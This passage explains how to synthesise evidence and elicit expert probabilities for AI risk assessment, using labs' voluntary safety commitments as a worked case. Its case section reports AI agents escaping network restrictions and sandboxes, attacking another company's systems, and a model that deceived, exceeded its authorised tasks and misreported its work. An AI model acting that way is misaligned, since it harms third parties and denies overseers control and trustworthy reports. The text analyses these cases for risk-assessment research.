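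Next they search purposively, looking for evidence on particular parts of the theory. A Cochrane team fixes its search in advance, but a realist team runs new searches whenever the theory changes. Wong and colleagues warn that a single predefined search may mean the reviewers didn't think enough about what they were finding. The smoking team ended up with 99 articles.

Reviewers then judge the evidence for relevance (whether it can help to build or test the theory) and rigour (whether the method that produced it is credible). They apply both criteria to individual passages and results, so a survey with a poor sample might still contribute a trustworthy description of how police enforce a law.

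The reviewers use this material to build context-mechanism-outcome configurations, which are claims of the form "in this context, this mechanism produces this outcome". The smoking team noticed that smokers often supported a ban. They searched further and found two likely mechanisms, a wish to protect children from harm and regret at having started smoking.

Finally, the reviewers compare the evidence with the theory of how the policy was supposed to work, revise the theory, and search again if the revision raises new questions. The smoking team used their finished theory to infer what would probably happen if a place without a ban proposed one. They expected little opposition from the tobacco industry and found no basis for the claim that such a law would be unenforceable.

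A realist review can take a long time, so policymakers who can't wait sometimes commission a shorter version called a rapid realist review. *Changing Primary School Children's Engagement in Active School Travel* used one to study schemes for getting children to walk or cycle to school.

### What a theoretical paper can contribute

A theoretical paper gets no weight in a meta-analysis because it has no effect estimate, but it can supply a mechanism in a realist synthesis. For example, to help explain why smokers in surveys supported a smoking ban, one team used John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others.

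For companies' safety promises, the equivalent might be an economic model of a race in which each company cuts back on safety because it expects the others to do the same. The model suggests why promises could fail and in what context to look for failures. It can't show that this mechanism operated at a particular company, so a reviewer also needs records of what the company did.

Reviewers also have to adapt the rigour criterion. A theoretical paper has no data-collection method to check, so they would check its inference and premises, as with the argument about switching off. They use evidence of mechanisms, in Russo and Williamson's sense, when they test the theory.

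### Do voluntary commitments hold models back?

The programme theory behind voluntary commitments goes roughly as follows. A company publishes a condition, such as a level of capability, and the safeguards it must have before going further. When a model meets the condition, safety staff can point to the document and outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. Managers then find it easier to wait than to explain a breach. Three sets of events in 2026 tested this theory.

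The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, fits the theory closely. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

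The configuration might be that when rivals have made no matching promise, managers expect that stopping alone would put them behind without removing the danger, so they rewrite the promise.

A rival explanation is that the promise never bound the company in the way the theory requires. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. On that reading, Anthropic used an exception it had announced in advance. It may also have learned that some of the old conditions were badly designed. Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July, which is consistent with either learning or gradually weakening its commitments. To distinguish the two, a reviewer would have to check whether the company mainly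 loosened the parts that put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

In the summer OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's own agents and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release.

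OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, then held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Here the configuration would be that when a company's own tests indicate that a model has reached a written threshold, and the company can build the required safeguards within weeks, the document makes waiting the default and the company delays the release until the safeguards are ready.

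But the Hugging Face attack might have produced the same delay without a framework. A source told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the incident had set off a broader shift in thinking at the AI labs. One way to separate the two explanations is to look at which event each step followed. OpenAI says it paused training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the Critical level. So the framework seems to explain the delayed release better than the training pause, although both accounts depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to say.

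The company also decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, so it could keep its promise to wait for adequate safeguards and still be wrong about whether it had them. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after off-limits targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, using different simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

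A second pause came in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption had turned out to be false. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated a fix and attacked its own defences to look for other holes. Its test agents found some, including ways to escape their restricted environments. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days by its own count, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

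This fits the configuration from August, since a written condition had failed and the company could repair it quickly. But the company's first response may have been late. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure that requires staff to pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the procedure already covered that run, the company seems to have missed its own deadline by about two hours.

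On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Mint, the model was also less "lazy" than before when tasks became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

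The evidence here is weaker than for the pauses because it comes from press accounts, largely of a *Wall Street Journal* interview. It also leaves the mechanism unclear. In the quotations, Jain mentions a bar for release but not a published commitment. One possible configuration is that a company with a strong model already on sale applies its internal release standard strictly because it loses little by waiting.

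There are at least two other explanations. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI might have dropped the model for its quality alone. The company was also under legal and political pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Competition, however, gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, since Anthropic launched a new one on the same day. Minutes of the release decision would help a reviewer choose between these explanations, but they are not public.

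These cases suggest a narrower theory than the original. Written commitments seem to delay a model when the company can meet the condition by itself within weeks, and they tend to fail when keeping them depends on what rivals do. The OpenAI cases don't show what would happen if the safeguards took a year to build. The sample is also likely to be biased, because companies have good reason to announce delays made for safety and to keep quiet about crossing their own thresholds and carrying on.

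### Can another team get the same answer?

Another team with the same documents might well have written different configurations. Wong and colleagues largely accept this. They describe appraising evidence as a series of judgements and say that following a set protocol doesn't guarantee a robust review.

Their remedy is for reviewers to report how they searched, why they included or excluded evidence, and what they changed along the way. For example, a review of participatory research began with 7,167 citations and narrowed them to 200 articles. The team then decided that the material was too varied and added two more selection questions, which left 83 articles. They published the questions and their reasons, so a sceptic can check whether they were steering towards convenient studies.

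Disclosure lets readers challenge a judgement, but it doesn't show how far the conclusions depend on who did the judging. To test this directly, two teams could work separately from the same documents and compare their configurations. This would take little work, because there are only a few dozen documents on each AI case. Following the reporting standards doesn't prove that a synthesis is good either. Among the published syntheses that Wong and colleagues analysed, the most common weakness was that reviewers hadn't properly engaged with realist principles of explanation. *A protocol to develop a Quality Assessment Tool for Realist Synthesis (QUATRES)* describes a planned tool for judging quality more directly.

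A more serious worry is that reviewers can make a realist theory fit any outcome. If a company keeps its promise, they can say the mechanism worked, and if it doesn't, they can say the context was wrong and add another condition to the context afterwards.

The reply is that reviewers must test their explanations on evidence that could contradict them, and Wong and colleagues make repeated testing central to the method. How much protection this gives depends on the test. The August configuration implied that the next pause would be short and would end when OpenAI declared the problem fixed, as the September pause did. But a company simply alarmed by repeated escapes would have behaved the same way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the successful prediction adds almost no support for the configuration.

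The narrower theory makes a prediction that is easier to refute. Suppose a company finds that meeting a written condition will take many months while a rival is about to release a comparable model. The theory implies that the company will rewrite the condition. If the company waits, that should count heavily against the theory, provided the reviewers recorded the prediction beforehand and don't explain the result away by citing a newly discovered feature of the context.

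### Combining numbers with accounts

Mixed-methods reviews have the narrower purpose of combining quantitative studies with qualitative ones, such as interview studies. They follow three main designs. The counts below come from *Convergent and sequential synthesis designs*, which classified 459 of these reviews.

In the **convergent integrated** design, reviewers convert all the findings into one form and analyse them together. About 70% of the reviews did this, and nearly all of those produced a synthesis in words. The design suits questions that quantitative and qualitative studies both address directly. For example, a review of the weaknesses AI agents use to get round restrictions could combine incident counts and investigators' descriptions in one list. The design works badly when the size of an effect matters. The risk ratio and interval from the novice biology trial would become something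 like "models did not clearly help novices", and readers could no longer tell that the trial was compatible with more than a doubling.

In the **convergent segregated** design, reviewers synthesise each kind of evidence separately and then compare the results. About a quarter of the reviews used some version of it. *Blood test result communication in primary care*, a protocol for a planned review, chose this design because the reviewers couldn't know in advance whether both kinds of evidence would address each question. AI risk assessors are usually in the same position, so this design is the safest default for them.

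*Psychosocial support interventions to improve treatment outcomes for people living with tuberculosis* uses a matrix to record whether its two syntheses supported each other (convergence), contradicted each other (dissonance) or added to each other (complementarity), or whether one had little or nothing to offer (silence). In the same kind of matrix, the novice trial's completion counts and its participants' preference for YouTube would count as convergence, since neither shows a clear advantage for the models. For an engineered epidemic, the cell for observed outcomes would be marked silent, so readers would see that the assessment rested on arguments and estimates.

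Review methodologists disagree on whether dissonance is possible. *Evidence synthesis summary formats for clinical guideline development group members*, another protocol, uses a version of the segregated design in which reviewers arrange complementary findings into one line of reasoning, on the view that neither kind of evidence can refute the other. That may hold when interviews explain how patients feel about a treatment and trials measure whether it works, but in AI risk the streams often address the same quantity, so one can refute the other. The novice trial, for example, refuted the forecast of its completion rates. A matrix for AI risk therefore needs a place to record contradictions between streams.

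The **sequential** design uses the results of one synthesis to decide what to look for in the next. Fewer than 5% of the reviews used it, but it suits theoretical arguments well. Assessors could first do a review of reasons to list the premises and objections, then search for test results on the premises where reviewers disagree most. For Carlsmith's argument, they would have started with the premises on the difficulty of alignment and on human disempowerment.

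### Rating confidence in qualitative findings

GRADE can't rate a finding such as "safety staff use written thresholds to argue for delay", because the finding has no effect estimate. The GRADE working group developed a companion scheme, GRADE-CERQual, for such findings. *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings* defines confidence as the extent to which a finding reasonably represents the phenomenon of interest, so high confidence doesn't mean that an effect is large or common.

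*Health workers' perceptions and experiences of using mHealth technologies* explains the four components that reviewers consider. Methodological limitations are problems in how researchers designed or conducted the studies. Coherence is how well the finding fits the data. Adequacy is whether the data are plentiful and rich enough. Relevance is whether the studies apply to the people and setting in the review question. In *Well-being of health workers providing maternal and newborn care*, two reviewers rated their concerns about each component on a scale from "no or very minor" to "serious". They started every finding at high confidence and lowered it where the concerns were important.

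A reviewer using CERQual would probably have very low confidence in the finding that a written threshold led OpenAI to delay Astra's release. The methodological limitations are a serious concern because the main evidence is the company's public account of its own motives, and CERQual was designed for research studies. The finding is only partly coherent, since OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack as well as the threshold. The data are thin, just a few paragraphs about one company. Their relevance is adequate for a claim about OpenAI but poor for one about AI developers in general. Interviews with the people who made such decisions at several companies, conducted by researchers the companies had not chosen, would improve the rating on all four components.

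## Asking experts for probabilities

Risk assessments also need probabilities from experts. Interviews can't supply these, although they might explain why a company held a model back. In structured expert elicitation, an analyst obtains the probabilities by following a documented protocol designed to reduce bias and let other people check the result.

The protocol works against four main biases. Anchoring is staying too close to the first number one thinks of or hears. Overconfidence here means giving ranges that are too narrow. Availability is judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Deference is moving towards the view of a senior or confident colleague.

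### From choosing experts to the final estimate

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much newer models would help novices in a laboratory. She first chooses experts who know different parts of the problem, such as virologists who have trained students and people who test language models. She writes down her selection criteria, because her choice of experts can determine the result. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that "AI safety leaders" are already very concerned about AI, so their average risk estimate will be higher than that of experts in general. Each choice matters more when the panel is small, as in one elicitation on AI-assisted cyberattacks that used nine experts.

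Next she writes the question so that every expert estimates the same thing and a stranger could look up the answer. "Will AI help novices make viruses?" is too vague. A better version is "If researchers repeat the 2025 novice trial with the leading models of January 2027, what percentage of the language-model group will complete all three core tasks within eight weeks?" This question will resolve only if someone repeats the trial, and many questions about AI risk will never resolve. Careful wording still helps in those cases, because two experts who picture different events can seem to disagree when they don't.

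Before anyone answers, the analyst sends every expert the same summary of the evidence, including the 5.2% completion rate from the first trial. This is the defence against availability, since an expert who watched a model write a flawless laboratory protocol last week may otherwise start from that memory. She also has the experts practise on questions whose answers she knows. The ranges that people call 90% certain often contain the true value only about half the time, and seeing this happen to their own ranges encourages them to widen the next ones. (She can also use such seed questions to score experts and weight their answers.)

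The experts then make a first estimate in private. One format asks for quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that an expert thinks has only a 1 in 20 chance of being above the truth. Another is the four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

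The order matters because people who give a best guess first tend to anchor on it and set their limits too close to it. The fourth step helps reduce overconfidence, because experts find it easier to say how confident they are in a range they chose than to produce a range for a confidence level someone else set.

To compare experts, the analyst stretches or shrinks each range to the same confidence level. If one of them answers 3%, 30% and 10%, and is 70% confident, the 90% range is:

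lower limit = 10 − (10 − 3) × 90/70 = 1

upper limit = 10 + (30 − 10) × 90/70 ≈ 36

This is crude because it assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence. It can also produce impossible values, such as negative percentages, which the analyst has to cut off. For a one-off event, such as a catastrophe happening by 2030, experts skip the fourth step. The event will either happen or not, so no measured value could fall inside a range of "2% to 10%".

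After the first round, a facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names and asks for the reasoning behind the highest and lowest ones. Much of the benefit comes from finding that people interpreted the question differently. For example, someone who answered 40% may have assumed that the novices had a supervisor. Leaving the names off reduces deference, and so does asking the most senior person to speak last.

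The experts then estimate again in private, so nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. They also record their reasons, so a reviewer can see which estimates share a source and which to redo if a study turns out to be wrong.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Three well-known protocols arrange these steps differently. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A group around the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified version of Delphi. The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield framework, SHELF.

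| | Do experts meet? | Must they agree? | How are the answers combined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Usually not. They see the group's anonymous answers and reasons in writing | No, though many studies set a threshold for declaring consensus | By a median or mean of the last round |
| IDEA | Yes, in person or online, between two private estimates | No | By a formula, often a simple average |
| SHELF | Yes, in a workshop with a facilitator | Yes, on one probability distribution | By discussion |

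In SHELF, experts first make private judgements. They then discuss what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing all of them, and agree on a distribution for that observer, without having to give up their own opinions. This gives an analyst one distribution to feed into a model, along with the group's reasoning. A dominant participant can shape what the group decides the observer would believe, so a lot depends on the facilitator.

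Delphi limits that danger because answers are anonymous. But an expert who sees that most of the group answered 5% may move towards 5% just because others chose it, and written comments are a slow way to discover that two people read a question differently. Dissenters may also drop out between rounds, which makes the group look more united than it was.

For most AI risk questions, IDEA seems the best fit. Experts disagree enormously on these questions, as the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument did, and a protocol that ends in agreement would hide that disagreement, which is the most useful thing an assessor could learn. IDEA keeps the individual final estimates and still lets experts clear up misunderstandings by talking. A good protocol can remove some known sources of error, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, and if nobody will ever learn the answer, it can't show that the estimate is right.

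### Opinion surveys and the wording of questions

Researchers running an opinion survey usually ask each person for one estimate, without giving respondents shared evidence or having them discuss the question. They can reach thousands of people this way and show how opinion varies across a field, but they don't find out when a respondent misreads a question.

The best-known example is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which has questioned authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. In the 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labour"). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second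 by 2116.

That ordering makes little sense. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. One possible explanation is that people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon, and pictured the obstacles in each. An assessment that cites either date as what AI researchers expect should also quote the question that produced it.

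The gap also appears in the latest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for machine intelligence was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, while the date for all occupations was 2098. The 56-year difference between the two wordings is about eleven times the shift since 2023. Anyone tracking expert opinion over time therefore has to keep the wording fixed, and preferably the people too, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does by questioning the same experts repeatedly.

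The questions about catastrophe have a similar problem. In 2023 one group of experts estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The second question covers fewer cases, yet its median was 10%. The availability heuristic would explain the difference, since naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

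Portfolio reports that by the 2024 survey the median on the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Because most people answer such questions in round numbers, a small change in opinion can move the median that far, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that concern doubled.

The latest sample also has limits. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find participants. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

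People often drop careful wording when they repeat a result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median researcher's view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so the researchers may think the chance of everyone dying is well below 10%.

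AI researchers can seem almost unconcerned about existential risk when asked a different kind of question. In a UK study that asked researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because someone can put a 10% chance on disaster and still worry more about surveillance or fraud. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI, so the 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers.

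In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The figure matches a poll by the news site Cybernews, which is almost certainly the original source. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The researchers had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints.

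Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, about 55% in total. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points either way, so the poll can't show that a majority of AI researchers want a slowdown or a pause.

The opening lines of Alliancy's article omit a condition from another of the survey's results. They say that nearly two thirds of respondents consider a major risk within five years plausible. In Playtech's account, 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI system *capable of improving itself* would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Plausible" also isn't a probability. One respondent may use it for 2% and another for 60%, so an assessor can't combine the answers with anything else.

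### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

The largest structured exercise on AI risk so far falls between these surveys and a full elicitation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi study that they ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it.

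The experts considered 24 types of risk, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks in their own area, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "Business as Usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "Pragmatic Mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons and could revise their own. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed every round.

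Under Business as Usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and it was 18.0% for the centralisation of power. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%). The probability fell most for competition between developers (from about 17% to 7%) and dangerous capabilities.

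The meaning of those percentages depends on the definition of catastrophe. A harm qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. US agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

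The financial threshold is also inconsistent. The scale given to experts describes a catastrophic loss both as "economic collapse" and as $100 billion or more, but $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert estimating the chance of economic collapse would give a far lower probability than one estimating the chance of a $100 billion loss. The team originally set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls into neither level. It would therefore be wrong to report the result for any of the 18 risks as "experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths".

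The answer format may have raised the numbers too. Psychologists have found that people who spread probability over a list of categories drift towards giving each an equal share, which here would be 20%. This would inflate unlikely outcomes the most, and could partly explain why even risks such as toxic content were still given at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Asking some of the experts only about catastrophic harm would help test this. To save time, the team also filled in each expert's previous answers at the start of later rounds. This encourages experts to anchor on their first estimates, even though the method is meant to let them revise those estimates.

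A few high estimates can pull an average well above what most of the group believes. If eight experts say 2% and two say 50%, the mean is 11.6%. This may well have happened in the study by Saeri and colleagues, who report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The team recruited participants by emailing experts in a database, asking participants for nominations, posting a public self-nomination form, and using professional networks. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited through the first two channels, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 participants presumably came through the remaining channels, where the response rate is unknown. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks are probably more worried than those who don't, and asking them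 only about their own specialities may add to this bias. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the participants were specialists with no record of accurate forecasting. They describe the results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which for an estimate of 10% allows anything from 1% to 100%.

The probabilities should not be added, because the 24 categories overlap. If a company racing its rivals released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and governance failure. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer from the 18 risks that experts expect at least one catastrophe, because the researchers never asked for that joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

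The published averages for the 18 risks don't show how likely the experts thought it was that at least one AI catastrophe would happen by 2030. Adding 18 probabilities of 10% gives an impossible 180%. Treating the risks as independent gives 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every catastrophe counted under the smaller risks also counted under the largest one, the chance of at least one would be just 21.5%. The averages are compatible with any figure from 21.5% up, including figures above 85%, and because different experts rated different risks, nobody can work out the panel's overall estimate from them. Asking each participant one more question, on the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030, would have supplied it.

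The same caution applies to the policy conclusion. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most established risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites dam-safety guidelines in support, but dam engineers apply such limits to a defined failure with an estimated number of deaths. The 10% in the Delphi study covers anything from a mass epidemic to a $100 billion loss. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

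The team kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring experts on a budget figure, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. For competition, the drop from 17% to 7% between scenarios reflects how much each expert expected the policies they imagined to help, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of any particular policy.

The study is more useful for ranking risks than for measuring them, though the top of the ranking is nearly a tie. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information, in fifth place, has 3.44. The experts' written reasons may be more valuable than their scores, because assessors can check the reasons against later events. All the estimates predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so an expert who gave a low figure because they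 thought agents would not break into other companies' systems now has a reason to raise it.

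## Scoring and weighting experts with Cooke's classical model

The Delphi study averaged its experts' probabilities without testing how good any of them was at estimating. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s that does test them. The analyst asks target questions, which she wants answered, and seed questions, whose answers she knows or will soon learn. She scores each expert on the seed questions and uses the scores as weights when she averages the answers to the target questions. The name "classical model" comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing that treats each expert as a hypothesis (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*).

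Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every question, seed or target. For the repeat of the novice trial, the target question is what percentage of the language-model group will complete all three core tasks. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, answer it along with ten seed questions about the results of earlier laboratory courses, such as the share of students who kept a cell culture alive for two weeks.

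The seed questions have to come from the experts' own field, because scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict how well experts do on questions about their subject. The questions also shouldn't test memory, because remembering a course's published results doesn't show how well an expert judges her own uncertainty.

### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the 50% quantile, from there to the 95% quantile, and above it. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers fall into these bins with probabilities

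p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many of the N true answers fell into each of the expert's bins and divides by N. This gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). She then measures how far s is from p with the relative entropy:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero when the shares match p exactly and grows as they move away from it. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

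Finally, she multiplies I(s, p) by 2N and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which has three degrees of freedom because the fourth share follows from the other three. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would end up at least this far from p by chance.

Of the ten true answers, none fell in A's lowest bin, five in the next, four in the next and one above A's 95% quantile. So s = (0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and

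I(s, p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.075

2 × 10 × 0.075 ≈ 1.5, which gives a calibration score of 0.68

B's counts were 3, 2, 1 and 4. Only three of the ten answers fell inside B's 90% ranges. The relative entropy is about 1.06, the statistic is 21.1, and the calibration score is 0.0001.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, uses the p-value only to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities. He stresses that he does not use it to decide whether to reject experts, as statisticians normally do with hypotheses.

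The calibration score does not depend on how close an expert's best guess was. A median that is 30 points off does not lower the score as long as the true answer falls inside the range, so an expert could score well with ranges too wide to be useful. C came close to doing this. C's ranges were enormous, but the counts were 1, 4, 4 and 1, the best result possible with ten questions, which gave a calibration score of 0.83.

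### The information score

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution, usually one that spreads probability evenly over a plausible range. To set this range, the analyst normally takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. For a percentage, she can use 0 to 100. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of rare events often do, she works on a logarithmic scale.

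She assumes that the expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin. If rᵢ is the fraction of the background range that bin i covers, the score for one question is

information = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

For the target question, A's quantiles are 4%, 10% and 20%. The bins cover 4, 6, 10 and 80 points of the 100-point range, so

0.05 ln(0.05/0.04) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.06) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 1.46

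B answers 28%, 30% and 32% and scores 2.59, while C answers 2%, 30% and 80% and scores 0.14. An expert who answered 5%, 50% and 95% would score zero, because those quantiles match the background distribution.

Computing the information score doesn't require the true answer, and an expert can raise the score just by giving narrower ranges. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, because one expert's extreme answer widens the background range for everyone. For that reason, Cooke warns that information scores can't be compared exactly between studies.

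### Weights and the combined answer

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score on the seed questions. Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off, α, get a weight of zero. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that α is 0.05 and that each expert's average information score on the seed questions equals their information score on the target question.

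| Expert | Quantiles (%) | Seed answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10, 20 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.99 | 89% |
| B | 28, 30, 32 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 | 2.59 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| C | 2, 30, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 11% |

C is slightly better calibrated than A but gets about an eighth of A's weight because C's ranges are so wide. B would get almost no weight even without the cut-off, since B would need an information score of about 10,000 to match A. Calibration scores can differ between experts by many orders of magnitude, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor, so calibration dominates the product. The information score mostly affects the relative weights of experts who are reasonably well calibrated.

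The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

F(x) = 0.89 × F_A(x) + 0.11 × F_C(x)

F(x) is the probability that the true answer is x or less. For x = 10%, A's probability is 50% and C's is about 18%, so the combined probability is about 47%. Repeating this for other values of x gives combined quantiles of about 4%, 11% and 58%.

C has only 11% of the weight but raises the combined 95% quantile from 20% to 58%. C sees an even chance that more than 30% of the novices will finish. Weighted at 11%, that alone puts more than 5% of the combined probability above 30%, so the combined 95% quantile has to be above 30%. Averaging the experts' quantiles directly would have put it at about 26%.

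With equal weights for all three experts, the combined median would be about 28% instead of 11%. Whether performance weights usually give a more accurate answer than equal weights is an empirical question.

### Why honesty pays

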